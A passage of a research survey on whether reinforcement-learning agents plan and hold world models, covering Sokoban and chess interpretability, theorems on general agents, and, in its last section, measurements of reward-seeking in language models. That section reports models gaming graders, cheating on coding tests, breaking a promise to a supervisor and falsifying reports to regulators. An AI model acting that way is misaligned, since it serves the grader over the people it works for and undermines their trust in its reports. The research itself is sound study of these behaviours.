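The probe vectors clearly work, but random vectors sometimes changed the agent's route too. Their success rates for the route averaged about 30%, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so at least one random vector in each layer diverted the agent in well over half of the levels. Adding almost any vector to the short route may sometimes divert the agent from it. The box edit in layer 3 is therefore the cleanest result, because random vectors almost never had the same effect.

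In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the probes also detected the long route in squares that nobody had edited, so the network had filled in the rest of the plan itself after the edit.

### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the algorithm behind such plans. They studied another DRC agent, the one whose single channels were as interpretable as sparse-autoencoder features. They classed 59 of its 96 memory channels as *path channels*, which store planned moves. A high value in a "box right" channel at some square means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Some of these channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps and others hold later moves, so the network can store two different pushes for the same square.

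By examining the weights between channels, the researchers found how the network builds a route:

1. Weights that respond to the picture of the board put positive values next to boxes and targets.
2. *Plan extension kernels*, which are small grids of weights, pass these values on to the next square. They extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route normally turns only when it has to.
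3. Other weights add negative values at walls, and at boxes and targets where a route should end. These stop the extension.
4. If a route runs into a wall, the extension kernels pass the negative values back along it and erase its last part. A different direction can then take over at an earlier square, which amounts to backtracking.
5. Channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so the strongest one wins.

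The extension kernels encode where a box ends up after a push. That is part of a world model, although training rewarded the agent only for solving levels.

To test the backtracking step, Taufeeque and colleagues searched 512 levels for moments when a planned move faded sharply next to a square with a negative value. They then made the negative value positive. The planned move survived in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The lower figure is expected, since negative values in short-term channels also help the network choose between directions.

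For their main ablation, the researchers erased what a channel had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute its value from the current screen. This keeps the activations closer to normal than plain zeroing would. Erasing the stored contents of all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing those of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. In a fairer comparison, with equal numbers of channels, erasing a random set of 37 path channels still cut it by 41.3%. The other channels evidently contribute something, but the researchers found no clear meaning for 21 of them.

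Taufeeque and colleagues also changed path channels directly to make the agent take a different next move. This worked 86.3% of the time for the channels that store box movements, compared with 82.5% for edits based on a probe. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. They explain that the probes also give weight to channels that correlate with the plan without driving it. Edits to the last channels before the output worked 99.7% of the time, but these edits do little more than choose the action for the agent.

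A further experiment separated a route's length from how soon it connects. The agent loses a little reward with each step, and it usually picks the shorter route. The researchers wrote two unfinished routes into its memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares still to fill in. The network completed both and chose the longer one, whose signal arrived stronger. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. The agent therefore seems to favour whichever route connects first, which is normally the shorter one because routes grow at about the same speed. The experiment used a single hand-made level, but it shows that a network can have a real planning algorithm and still use a stand-in for what the reward measured.

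Four more agents, trained from different seeds, developed similar channels and kernels. The researchers still don't know what determines when the network switches between boxes, or why moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

### Where the plan runs out

Extending a route one square at a time should work on a board of any size. The agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards, however, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares. It solved one winding level at 20 by 20 but failed versions of it at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40. (The network's final layers fit only the training size, so for larger boards the researchers replaced them with a probe that predicted the next action.)

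To see why with a simplified calculation, suppose each extension multiplies the signal by $w$, so its strength after $d$ squares is $w^d$. With $w = 0.8$, about 11% of the signal remains after 10 squares and 4% after 15. That is enough on a small board, so training creates little pressure to strengthen the kernels. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 gives $w = 0.96$, which leaves 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 gives $w = 1.12$, and the signal grows with distance, so a wrong route would never fade.

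The real network behaved similarly, although it is not linear. When the researchers scaled up the kernels that update and maintain the memory, the agent solved the 40-by-40 level. The paper's main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but according to its appendix, the agent solved the level with a factor of 1.2, while 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop, unable to backtrack. With a factor of 1.2, the agent also solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, compared with 15 by 15 before scaling.

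The network fails on large boards because its weights are only as strong as the training boards required, even though its algorithm tracks the right things and would apply to larger boards. A test on large boards alone could not have distinguished this failure from reliance on the wrong feature. The repair is good evidence that the weights were too weak because it changed only the strength of the existing mechanism.

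### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for something similar in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The engine normally combines a neural network that proposes moves with a search program that tries out future moves. The researchers studied only the network, which has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without search.

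Reinforcement learning produced this network only indirectly. According to Jenner and colleagues, it learned through supervised training to match the results of searches guided by an earlier Leela model. Engines of this kind improve by playing against themselves, but this network learned from a fixed set of examples rather than its own trial and error, so it is weaker evidence about reward-trained agents than the Sokoban networks are.

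The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. *Attention heads* pass information between squares, and each head computes 4,096 numbers that set how much information each square takes from each square. Researchers can therefore examine what the network stores at the square where a future move will land.

The researchers used chess puzzles with one winning line of at least three moves (the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up). For each puzzle, they made a second position with a small change, such as a missing piece, that greatly affected the network's choice but barely affected a weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed position into the run on the original, one square at a time, and measured how much the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, fell.

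In the tenth layer, patching the square where the follow-up move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the square of the immediate move, even the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average. Three further results fit the idea that the network uses the follow-up move to choose the immediate one:

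- One attention head often carries information from the follow-up move's square to the immediate move's square. Setting that one number to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together.
- Some heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the follow-up move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they used for this test.
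- A simple probe predicted where the follow-up move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

These results come from a narrow selection of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 or so that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In 83% of those, compared with 47% before the selection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles, so the study does not show how much the network looks ahead in an ordinary game.

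Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied longer move sequences in the same network. The network held information about the player's later moves up to the seventh move in the sequence, counting both sides' moves, but that information was weak by the seventh. It seemed to process these later moves with some of the same attention heads it used for earlier ones, which suggests a reusable mechanism. The effects depended heavily on the pattern of squares in the puzzle, and some heads mattered mainly when checkmate was near. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves. Disrupting the activations at the follow-up square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, so it seems to consider more than one continuation. Cruz could not settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern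 matching.

### Solutions that the network finds and then overrides

Even a real look-ahead mechanism may not determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from each layer of the same network into its output stage to see which move would result. In many puzzles, a middle layer's activations favoured the correct move, but the final output was a different one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles".

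The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these positions. Patching the follow-up move's square had a similar but smaller effect, and probes predicted the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. Most of the correct moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

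Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour cautious play, so they tested this by adding a vector that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The edit recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The edited network solved 519 puzzles that the original had failed, and failed 129 that the original had solved. Random vectors did much worse, while vectors for some other chess concepts also helped, though less. The results support the idea that the network learned a preference for caution, but the researchers have not found how the network implements it.

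They also checked whether the training targets favoured the cautious move. They ran the search that produces those targets on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave 93.1% of its weight to the correct move, so the training objective does not explain the mistake. Such positions probably never came up in training, where caution is usually right, and the habit carried over to positions where it is wrong. Like the maze agent's pull towards the corner, this habit competes with a mechanism that gives the right answer.

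### Edits that leave the normal range

All these experiments assume that the edited network works in the same way as the unedited one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an edit can break this assumption. Suppose that a network's normal activations for one class of inputs fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Take two normal states, $c + u$ and $c + v$, and combine the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other. The result lies at a distance of

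$$\sqrt{u_1^2 + v_2^2}$$

from the centre. If $u = (r, 0)$ and $v = (0, r)$, this is $r\sqrt{2}$, which is outside the disc even though both original states were on its edge. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. Grant and colleagues also measured such shifts in three widely used editing methods.

An edit that pushes activations outside their normal range does no harm if the change has no effect on later layers. For example, if a later layer multiplies the activations by a matrix $W$, a shift $\delta$ with $W\delta = 0$ doesn't change the result, because $W(h + \delta) = Wh$. But an edit is dangerous if it activates a pathway the network doesn't normally use. That pathway may produce the behaviour the researcher predicted, which would seem to confirm a wrong account of how the network normally works.

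This objection applies to the maze agent's single activation of 5.5 and to the vectors that Bush and colleagues added to the Sokoban agent's memory. In the chess network, the vector that recovered the forgotten puzzles was half as long as a typical activation vector. Random vectors of the same length help control for general disruption, but they do not rule out an unusual pathway that responds only to the chosen direction. Resampling is safer because each value comes from a real run, though copying only some channels can still create an unnatural mixture. Mini and colleagues' comparison with cheese in the same place partly controls for that. Grant and colleagues propose training the editing method to keep its results close to normal activations. In small artificial tasks, this made edits work better on unfamiliar inputs.

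The case for planning in the Sokoban agents is the strongest of the three because it doesn't depend on one kind of edit. Taufeeque and colleagues found the extension kernels in the weights, which editing the activations doesn't change.

These studies don't show how common such mechanisms are, because the researchers chose networks that suited their methods. Mini and colleagues picked the maze agent because it misgeneralised and its choices were easy to see. The Sokoban network's memory is laid out like the board, and its behaviour had already suggested planning. The chess network has a separate set of activations for every square. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different architecture and in a DRC agent that played a small version of Pac-Man. However, they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

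## Proofs about what a capable agent must encode

A proof can show what every agent that meets its assumptions must represent, whatever the agent's architecture or training. Experiments on a few chosen networks cannot establish this for capable agents in general. But a proof is only useful if real agents meet its assumptions.

People often quote the good regulator theorem of 1970 as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller's policy is deterministic. A policy that takes the same action in every state is deterministic, so "always move right" would count as a model of a corridor. Richens and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a world model must estimate, within a known error, the transition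 probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

### Different worlds with the same values

In a deterministic maze where reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, a square $d$ steps from the goal has an optimal value of $\gamma^d$ if the first step is also discounted. Squares at the same distance from the goal therefore have the same optimal value.

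Suppose the coin in the corridor is on square 6. An agent on square 4 that moves right arrives on square 5. In a different corridor, the same move might carry the agent past the coin to square 7, which is also one step from the coin. Every value, every Q-value and the best policy would be the same in both corridors, so even perfect value estimates would not reveal whether the move leads to square 5 or square 7.

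An agent trained on one reward function can have accurate value estimates that fit more than one set of environment dynamics. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) uses the maze to introduce this *value equivalence* problem. To rule out the alternatives, researchers need to know how the agent acts in changed environments or how it pursues other goals.

### Agents that cope with changed environments

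Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study agents that make a single decision and are robust to changes in their environment. They assume the agent is told what has changed. The changes are *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value, for example by fixing a switch in the off position or shifting an object by two squares. Moving the coin in CoinRun is one such change. The agent must also be robust to random mixtures of these changes.

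If the agent decides optimally under all of these changes, its decisions are enough to work out the causal structure and the probabilities of every variable that influences the reward, including variables it can't observe. This holds for all but a negligible set of finely tuned environments. If the agent falls short of the optimum by at most $\delta$, its decisions still give an approximate model, which may lack weak causal links and whose error grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under such changes.

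The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether a hidden door is open and earns 1 for being right. When a switch is off, the door is open with unknown probability $p$. A researcher tells the agent that the switch is off and that somebody will force the door shut with probability $1-q$. The door is then open with probability $qp$, so an optimal agent bets on "open" only while $qp$ is above one half. If the agent changes its bet at $q = 0.625$, then $p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8$. The researcher repeats this with the switch on. If $p$ differs, the switch affects the door, and the agent's bets already reflected this effect.

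The theorem does not cover tasks where the agent's decision changes the parts of the environment that its reward depends on. That excludes most reinforcement learning, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to it. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with local changes to every relevant variable, and a CoinRun agent that runs past a moved coin does not meet this condition.

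The theorem also does not guarantee that training will produce a robust agent. If the training data are compatible with several causal structures that require different decisions, no learning method can reliably identify the right structure from those data alone.

### Agents that reach many goals

The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents that act over many steps. The environment must have finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must observe the state fully. The agent follows a deterministic policy and receives goals as instructions, such as "reach state A, then take action b, then reach state C". A goal can allow several alternative sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest one.

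Suppose that, for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$, with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with $P = 0.8$ and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate is within 0.06 of the true value at depth 101 and within 0.02 at depth 1,001. The bound is less informative for rare transitions. If $P = 0.01$, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than $P$, so the theorem does not guarantee that the agent has learned that the transition can happen.

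The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and uses its first action to see which it pursues:

1. Pick a transition to measure, and have the agent attempt it ten times.
2. Offer a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. It can take action $a$ first and then see the transition succeed at most $k$ times, or take action $b$ first and then see it succeed more than $k$ times.
3. Raise $k$ from 0 and note when the agent's first action switches from $b$ to $a$.

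If the transition succeeds with probability 0.8, the chance of at most seven successes is 32%, and the chance of at most eight is 62%. An optimal agent therefore switches at $k = 8$, from which the researcher can infer that the probability lies between about 0.74 and 0.84. More attempts narrow this range. An agent with a higher failure rate may switch too early or too late, which widens it.

Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only at reaching a desired state on the next step, its policy need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

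They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth tested, the agent failed some goals completely, so the theorem gave no guarantee about the recovered model's accuracy. The model's average error was still low, and it shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the goal depth the agent could handle. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a very small environment.

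*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to partially observed environments. For random policies, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that meets this condition can't avoid encoding the dynamics by randomising, although the recovered model is less accurate.

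Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any real agent is competent enough for the theorem to apply. They prove that if an agent's policy is not optimal and depends only on the current state and the goal, no failure rate below 1 holds at every depth. Some goal is always deep enough for its mistakes to add up. They therefore look at one transition at a time, using only goals whose best success rate depends on that transition. For a transition that passes their test, the error is at most

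$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

The second term does not shrink with depth, so with $\delta = 0.1$ and $P = 0.8$ it stays at 0.02. For transitions that do not pass the test, a model can fit the agent's behaviour and still be wrong about the environment. The test also requires the true transition probability as an input, so researchers can use it to check an agent against known dynamics but not to discover unknown ones.

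### Solving for the dynamics

Letcher and colleagues start from value estimates instead of actions. For an agent with Q-values for several goals $g$, the usual equation linking Q-values to the next state is

$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, M(g,s'), \qquad M(g,s') = r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g)$$

$M(g,s')$ is the value of arriving in state $s'$ for an agent pursuing goal $g$. Q-learning adjusts $Q$ to fit the environment's transitions. *P-learning* instead keeps the trained agent's $Q$ fixed and adjusts a candidate transition model $P$ until the Bellman equation holds as closely as possible. It needs the agent's Q-values, its policy and the reward function, but no observed transitions.

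With finitely many states, this is a system of linear equations, $MP = Q$, with one row of $M$ for each goal and one column for each possible next state. Suppose an action can lead to two states and the agent has learned two goals:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} P_1 \\ P_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives $1.5P_1 = 1.2$, so $P_1 = 0.8$ and $P_2 = 0.2$. No other pair fits.

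Now suppose the agent has only one goal and both states are equally far from it, so that $M = (0.7, 0.7)$. Then $Q = 0.7$ for every pair of probabilities, so every $P$ fits, and P-learning returns whatever guess it started from, such as (0.9, 0.1).

Near-ties in $M$ also make the estimate of $P$ sensitive to small errors. With $M = (0.75, 0.70)$, one goal determines $P$, because the two probabilities add up to 1, but an error of 0.02 in the Q-value shifts the estimate of $P_1$ by 0.4.

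How many goals it takes depends on how unpredictable the environment is:

- If every action has one certain outcome, one goal is enough for almost every reward function, because each state only needs its own distinct value of $M$. The usual maze reward is an exception, since equidistant squares tie.
- If an action can lead to at most $N$ states and the researcher knows which ones, $N-1$ goals are enough for almost every choice of rewards. If the researcher doesn't know which ones, the proof needs $2N-1$.
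- If an action may lead anywhere, the general guarantee needs at least as many goals as there are states.

These counts assume exact Q-values. Approximate Q-values make the recovered probabilities approximate too, though certain outcomes can still be recovered exactly if the errors are small enough.

More varied behaviour towards a single goal cannot always replace more goals. Letcher and colleagues prove that, with four or more states, there are environments in which no single reward function is enough to determine $P$, even given the Q-values of every possible policy at every discount factor.

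### One, four and twenty goals

They tested the theory in FourRooms, a grid of four connected rooms with 68 open squares. They recovered a model from each agent's Q-values, used the model to compute policies for two new goals, and ran those policies in the real environment. The table shows how many training goals were enough.

| Variant | Effect of a move | Training goals | Return on new goals |
|---|---|---|---|
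| Deterministic | Always goes the chosen way | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | Goes the chosen way half the time, otherwise to one side | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | Four squares send the agent to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The single-goal result is consistent with the maze example because, in the single-goal variant, the researchers subtracted a different random amount from the reward on each square, which breaks ties between equidistant squares. In the windy variant, they constrained the recovery procedure with the fact that the agent can only stay put or reach a neighbouring square. That leaves five possible squares, for which the theory requires four goals. The results in the teleporting variant exceeded the theory's general guarantee, which would require 68 goals.

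Reacher is a harder test because its states are continuous. The agent learned to move the fingertip of a two-jointed arm to four positions. Its Q-values were only roughly right, with a normalised error of 0.57, yet the recovered model's error was 0.00012. Policies computed in that model were near-optimal for goals the agent had not trained on, including reaching a given angular velocity, even though all the training goals were positions.

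The researchers then trained agents with 42 network sizes, using ten seeds for each. The agents' performance had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of the models recovered from them. The same procedure recovered worse models from weaker agents, which is evidence that the accuracy doesn't come from the procedure alone. But the correlation does not show that agents performed well because they had a good model of the arm, since better Q-values would improve both an agent's performance and the equations that P-learning solves.

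In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on positions and another on velocities. The models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The researchers take this as a sign that agents with different objectives can encode similar models. The shared errors could also come from the recovery network, which had the same design and settings both times.

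### A lookup table would pass

P-learning could recover the corridor's dynamics exactly from a table of the correct Q-value for every square, action and goal. But the table neither records nor computes where a move leads. The researcher's algorithm computes that from the Q-values, much as a powerful enough decoder can find the coin in raw pixels.

The proofs therefore establish the weakest of the three claims about a generalised representation, that the information is present, but not that the network holds it in a form later layers can use. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns whether the policy encodes a model, not whether the agent uses it, for example in planning. Similarly, the Reacher agent did not pursue velocity goals; researchers extracted a model from the agent and used it to compute new policies. The Sokoban agents are a stronger case, because researchers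 found part of a transition model in the weights and could change the agents' moves by editing their plans.

Limited capacity is one reason to expect a neural network to learn more than a lookup table. Letcher and colleagues cite work on environments whose dynamics take exponentially less circuitry to represent than their optimal Q-values. In such an environment, a network might do best to learn the dynamics and calculate values from them. This is plausible, but none of these theorems proves that training finds such a solution.

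The term "world model" adds confusion because people use it for predictors, representations and causal models, as Kori and Russo (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*. The proofs about many goals concern prediction and the proof about changed environments concerns causes, but none of them shows which representation a network uses.

The proofs usually don't apply to single-game agents, because these agents have learned only one goal. An agent that scores zero in Kangaroo once the monkeys are gone is not competent across many goals, so the theorems don't imply that it has encoded how the rest of the game works.

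Richens and colleagues show that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with changed environments than to reach new goals in the same environment. For example, if two variables always change together, an agent can predict both without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know this to predict what happens when somebody intervenes on one of them.

Conversely, an agent may represent the dynamics well but plan badly, and so fail the competence condition. A probe might then find what the theorem's algorithm misses. Richens and colleagues are nevertheless wary of relying on edits to activations, because they think that requiring an agent to respond sensibly to an edited world model is close to assuming that it already has a causal model. This objection seems weaker against the Sokoban experiments, which tested whether the agent would respond to such edits.

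### Explicit world models that predict badly

Some agents have a separate component that learns to predict the effects of their actions, which makes them a natural place to look for usable dynamics. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) examined three such systems on simple simulated control tasks. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn their models together with a controller for one task. LeWM learns to predict without reward, and a separate planner uses its predictions.

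The researchers call a world model *faithful* if it keeps all the information about the state and satisfies

$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s,a))$$

Here $f$ is the true dynamics, $r$ converts a state into the network's internal code, and $\hat f$ is the learned prediction. Predicting from the code must give the same result as letting the environment move and then encoding the new state. The test runs the model forward without new observations and compares its predicted codes with the codes for the states that actually occurred. A score of 100% is perfect, and 0% is no better than always predicting the average.

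The table shows some of the results for CartPole, where the agent has to swing a pole upright by moving a cart. "Images" means one image at a time plus the true velocities. The model received these velocities while encoding observations but not while predicting ahead.

| System and input | Score at 10 steps | Score at 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
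| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, images | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, images | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

Reward was a poor guide to the quality of the world model. Given images instead of the true state, TD-MPC2 earned almost as much reward, although its predictions 30 steps ahead were nearly worthless. LeWM predicted far better but earned much less reward, perhaps because swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps.

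Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider offer two explanations for how an agent can earn high reward despite poor predictions. Training on one task may allow shortcuts, or the policy and value networks may hold predictive information that the explicit model lacks, as P-learning would suggest. They do not test which explanation is right.

The test episodes behind the low scores used random actions chosen to cover many states, so they probably included situations that a trained controller rarely meets. In a separate simulation, the researchers kept the dynamics exact and added noise only to the encoder. The score collapsed while reward could stay high, so a low score can come from small encoding errors that grow over the prediction. The researchers present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that good control implies an accurate model, and do not claim that all world models fail in this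 way.

Their last experiment tests whether having information is enough to be able to use it. They passed the true CartPole state through up to three layers of a fixed, reversible transformation before giving it to LeWM, so the input always determined the state exactly. LeWM's controller solved the task with zero or one layer, when the error in reading positions from LeWM's code was at most about 0.5% of the error for a shuffled control. With two layers, the error rose above 1.5%, and the controller failed.

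## The same question for language models trained with reinforcement learning

Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. The model writes an answer or works through a task, a grader scores the result, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For coding tasks, the grader is often a program that runs tests on the model's code.

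The CoinRun agent learned only from playing one game, whereas a language model has learned from a vast amount of text, including text about keys, exams and graders, before it earns its first reward. Brown and Young note that frontier systems typically go through several training stages, and in their small maze agents, preferences from an earlier stage persisted through a later one. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model in many environments, so a shortcut that works in only one of them earns little reward overall. But all the environments have a grader, and predicting what the grader will reward can earn reward in every one.

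### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the kind of task that earlier researchers gave to small agents. The model received a grid as text, with one token (a unit of text) per square, and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from open floors to mazes. The model made fewer optimal moves as the grids became larger and more crowded with walls. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model showed no sign of a habit such as heading for the top right corner.

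The researchers then added a key. The table shows the results of about 100 runs in each kind of grid.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Optimal moves | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door on the way | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Key, but no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17% |
| Two optimal routes, key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

Without a door, the key was useless, yet 75% of the model's non-optimal moves went towards it. Agents in Langosco and colleagues' game of keys and chests also hoarded keys, but they had learned in training that more keys led to more reward. GPT-OSS-20B may have learned from text that keys are usually worth having, or it may have responded to the prompt, which explained what keys do. The evidence that the key did harm is weak. The success rates in the last two rows differ by about four runs in a hundred,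 which could easily be chance. The 67.3% also needs to be compared with how often the model took the same route when there was no key along it.

Arghal and colleagues also probed the model's activations before and after it reasoned in writing about its next move. Nonlinear probes recovered a coarse map showing roughly where the agent and the goal were, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. After the reasoning, the activations held more information about the next move and less about the layout and later moves. The prompt already contains the whole grid, so results from such flexible probes need the usual controls, such as a comparison with an untrained network, before they count as evidence that the model computed a map. The agreement between the map and the moves is also only a correlation.

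This evidence doesn't isolate what reinforcement learning contributed. GPT-OSS-20B is a finished model, so its map, its plans and its tendency to pursue keys could all come from pretraining. Separating the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning requires comparing checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different stages of training.

### Beliefs in place of coins

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compared such checkpoints to measure *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. "Belief" here means information that affects the model's behaviour as if it were true. The team's summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number,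 but stray metadata showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. A simulated boat that spins in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, but has no concept of a grader. A language model that could cheat on a coding test but doesn't, because it expects the grader to notice, is seeking reward while behaving as intended.

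In ordinary training, what the developer wants and what the grader rewards mostly coincide, like the coin and the right-hand wall in CoinRun. Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing the model's beliefs. They did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test. They used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which continues training on invented articles, memos and textbooks that present a claim as fact:

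1. Pick a harmless choice of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. Train one copy of the checkpoint on documents in which the grader prefers single quotation marks and another authority prefers double ones. Train a second copy on the reverse. The documents describe only preferences and never show a model acting on them.
3. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses single quotation marks.

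Let $R_1$ be the rate of single quotation marks in the copy that learned that the grader prefers them, and $R_2$ the rate in the copy that learned the reverse. Højmark and colleagues measure the difference between the two in log-odds:

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. A fixed liking for one style raises both terms and cancels out.

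The second authority is necessary because the researchers found a fault in a simpler version. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European Union law favoured a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns only what its grader likes could conclude that users like it too. Setting the grader's and users' preferences in open conflict blocks this inference.

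The tests covered three style choices and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law, included as a control that should matter little. This gave six pairs of authorities and 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. The four checkpoints came from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap between the grader and each other authority grew in the grader's favour from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps among the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents about authorities in general. The grader's advantage clearly grew on short Python tasks and on a task about promises, but results were mixed on two of the other main evaluations.

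A test with higher stakes also used the promise task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then needed that tool to finish the job. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks no matter what while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, and the last column gives the result of applying the formula above to these rates.

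| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it was given any documents. The belief that the grader rewards finishing therefore did not create the promise-breaking, although the opposite belief nearly eliminated it. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

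### How far to trust the belief test

Fine-tuning on documents changes a model's weights, which moving a coin does not, so the method tests a modified network to draw conclusions about the original. Højmark and colleagues therefore tried it on models whose dispositions they knew. They trained three copies of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each copy had been trained to please. On the other three main evaluations, the copy trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on average, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way.

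Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests provided a more independent check. For one, the average gap in the grader's favour on a style choice rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 after the training. For the other, it rose only from 2 to 15, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

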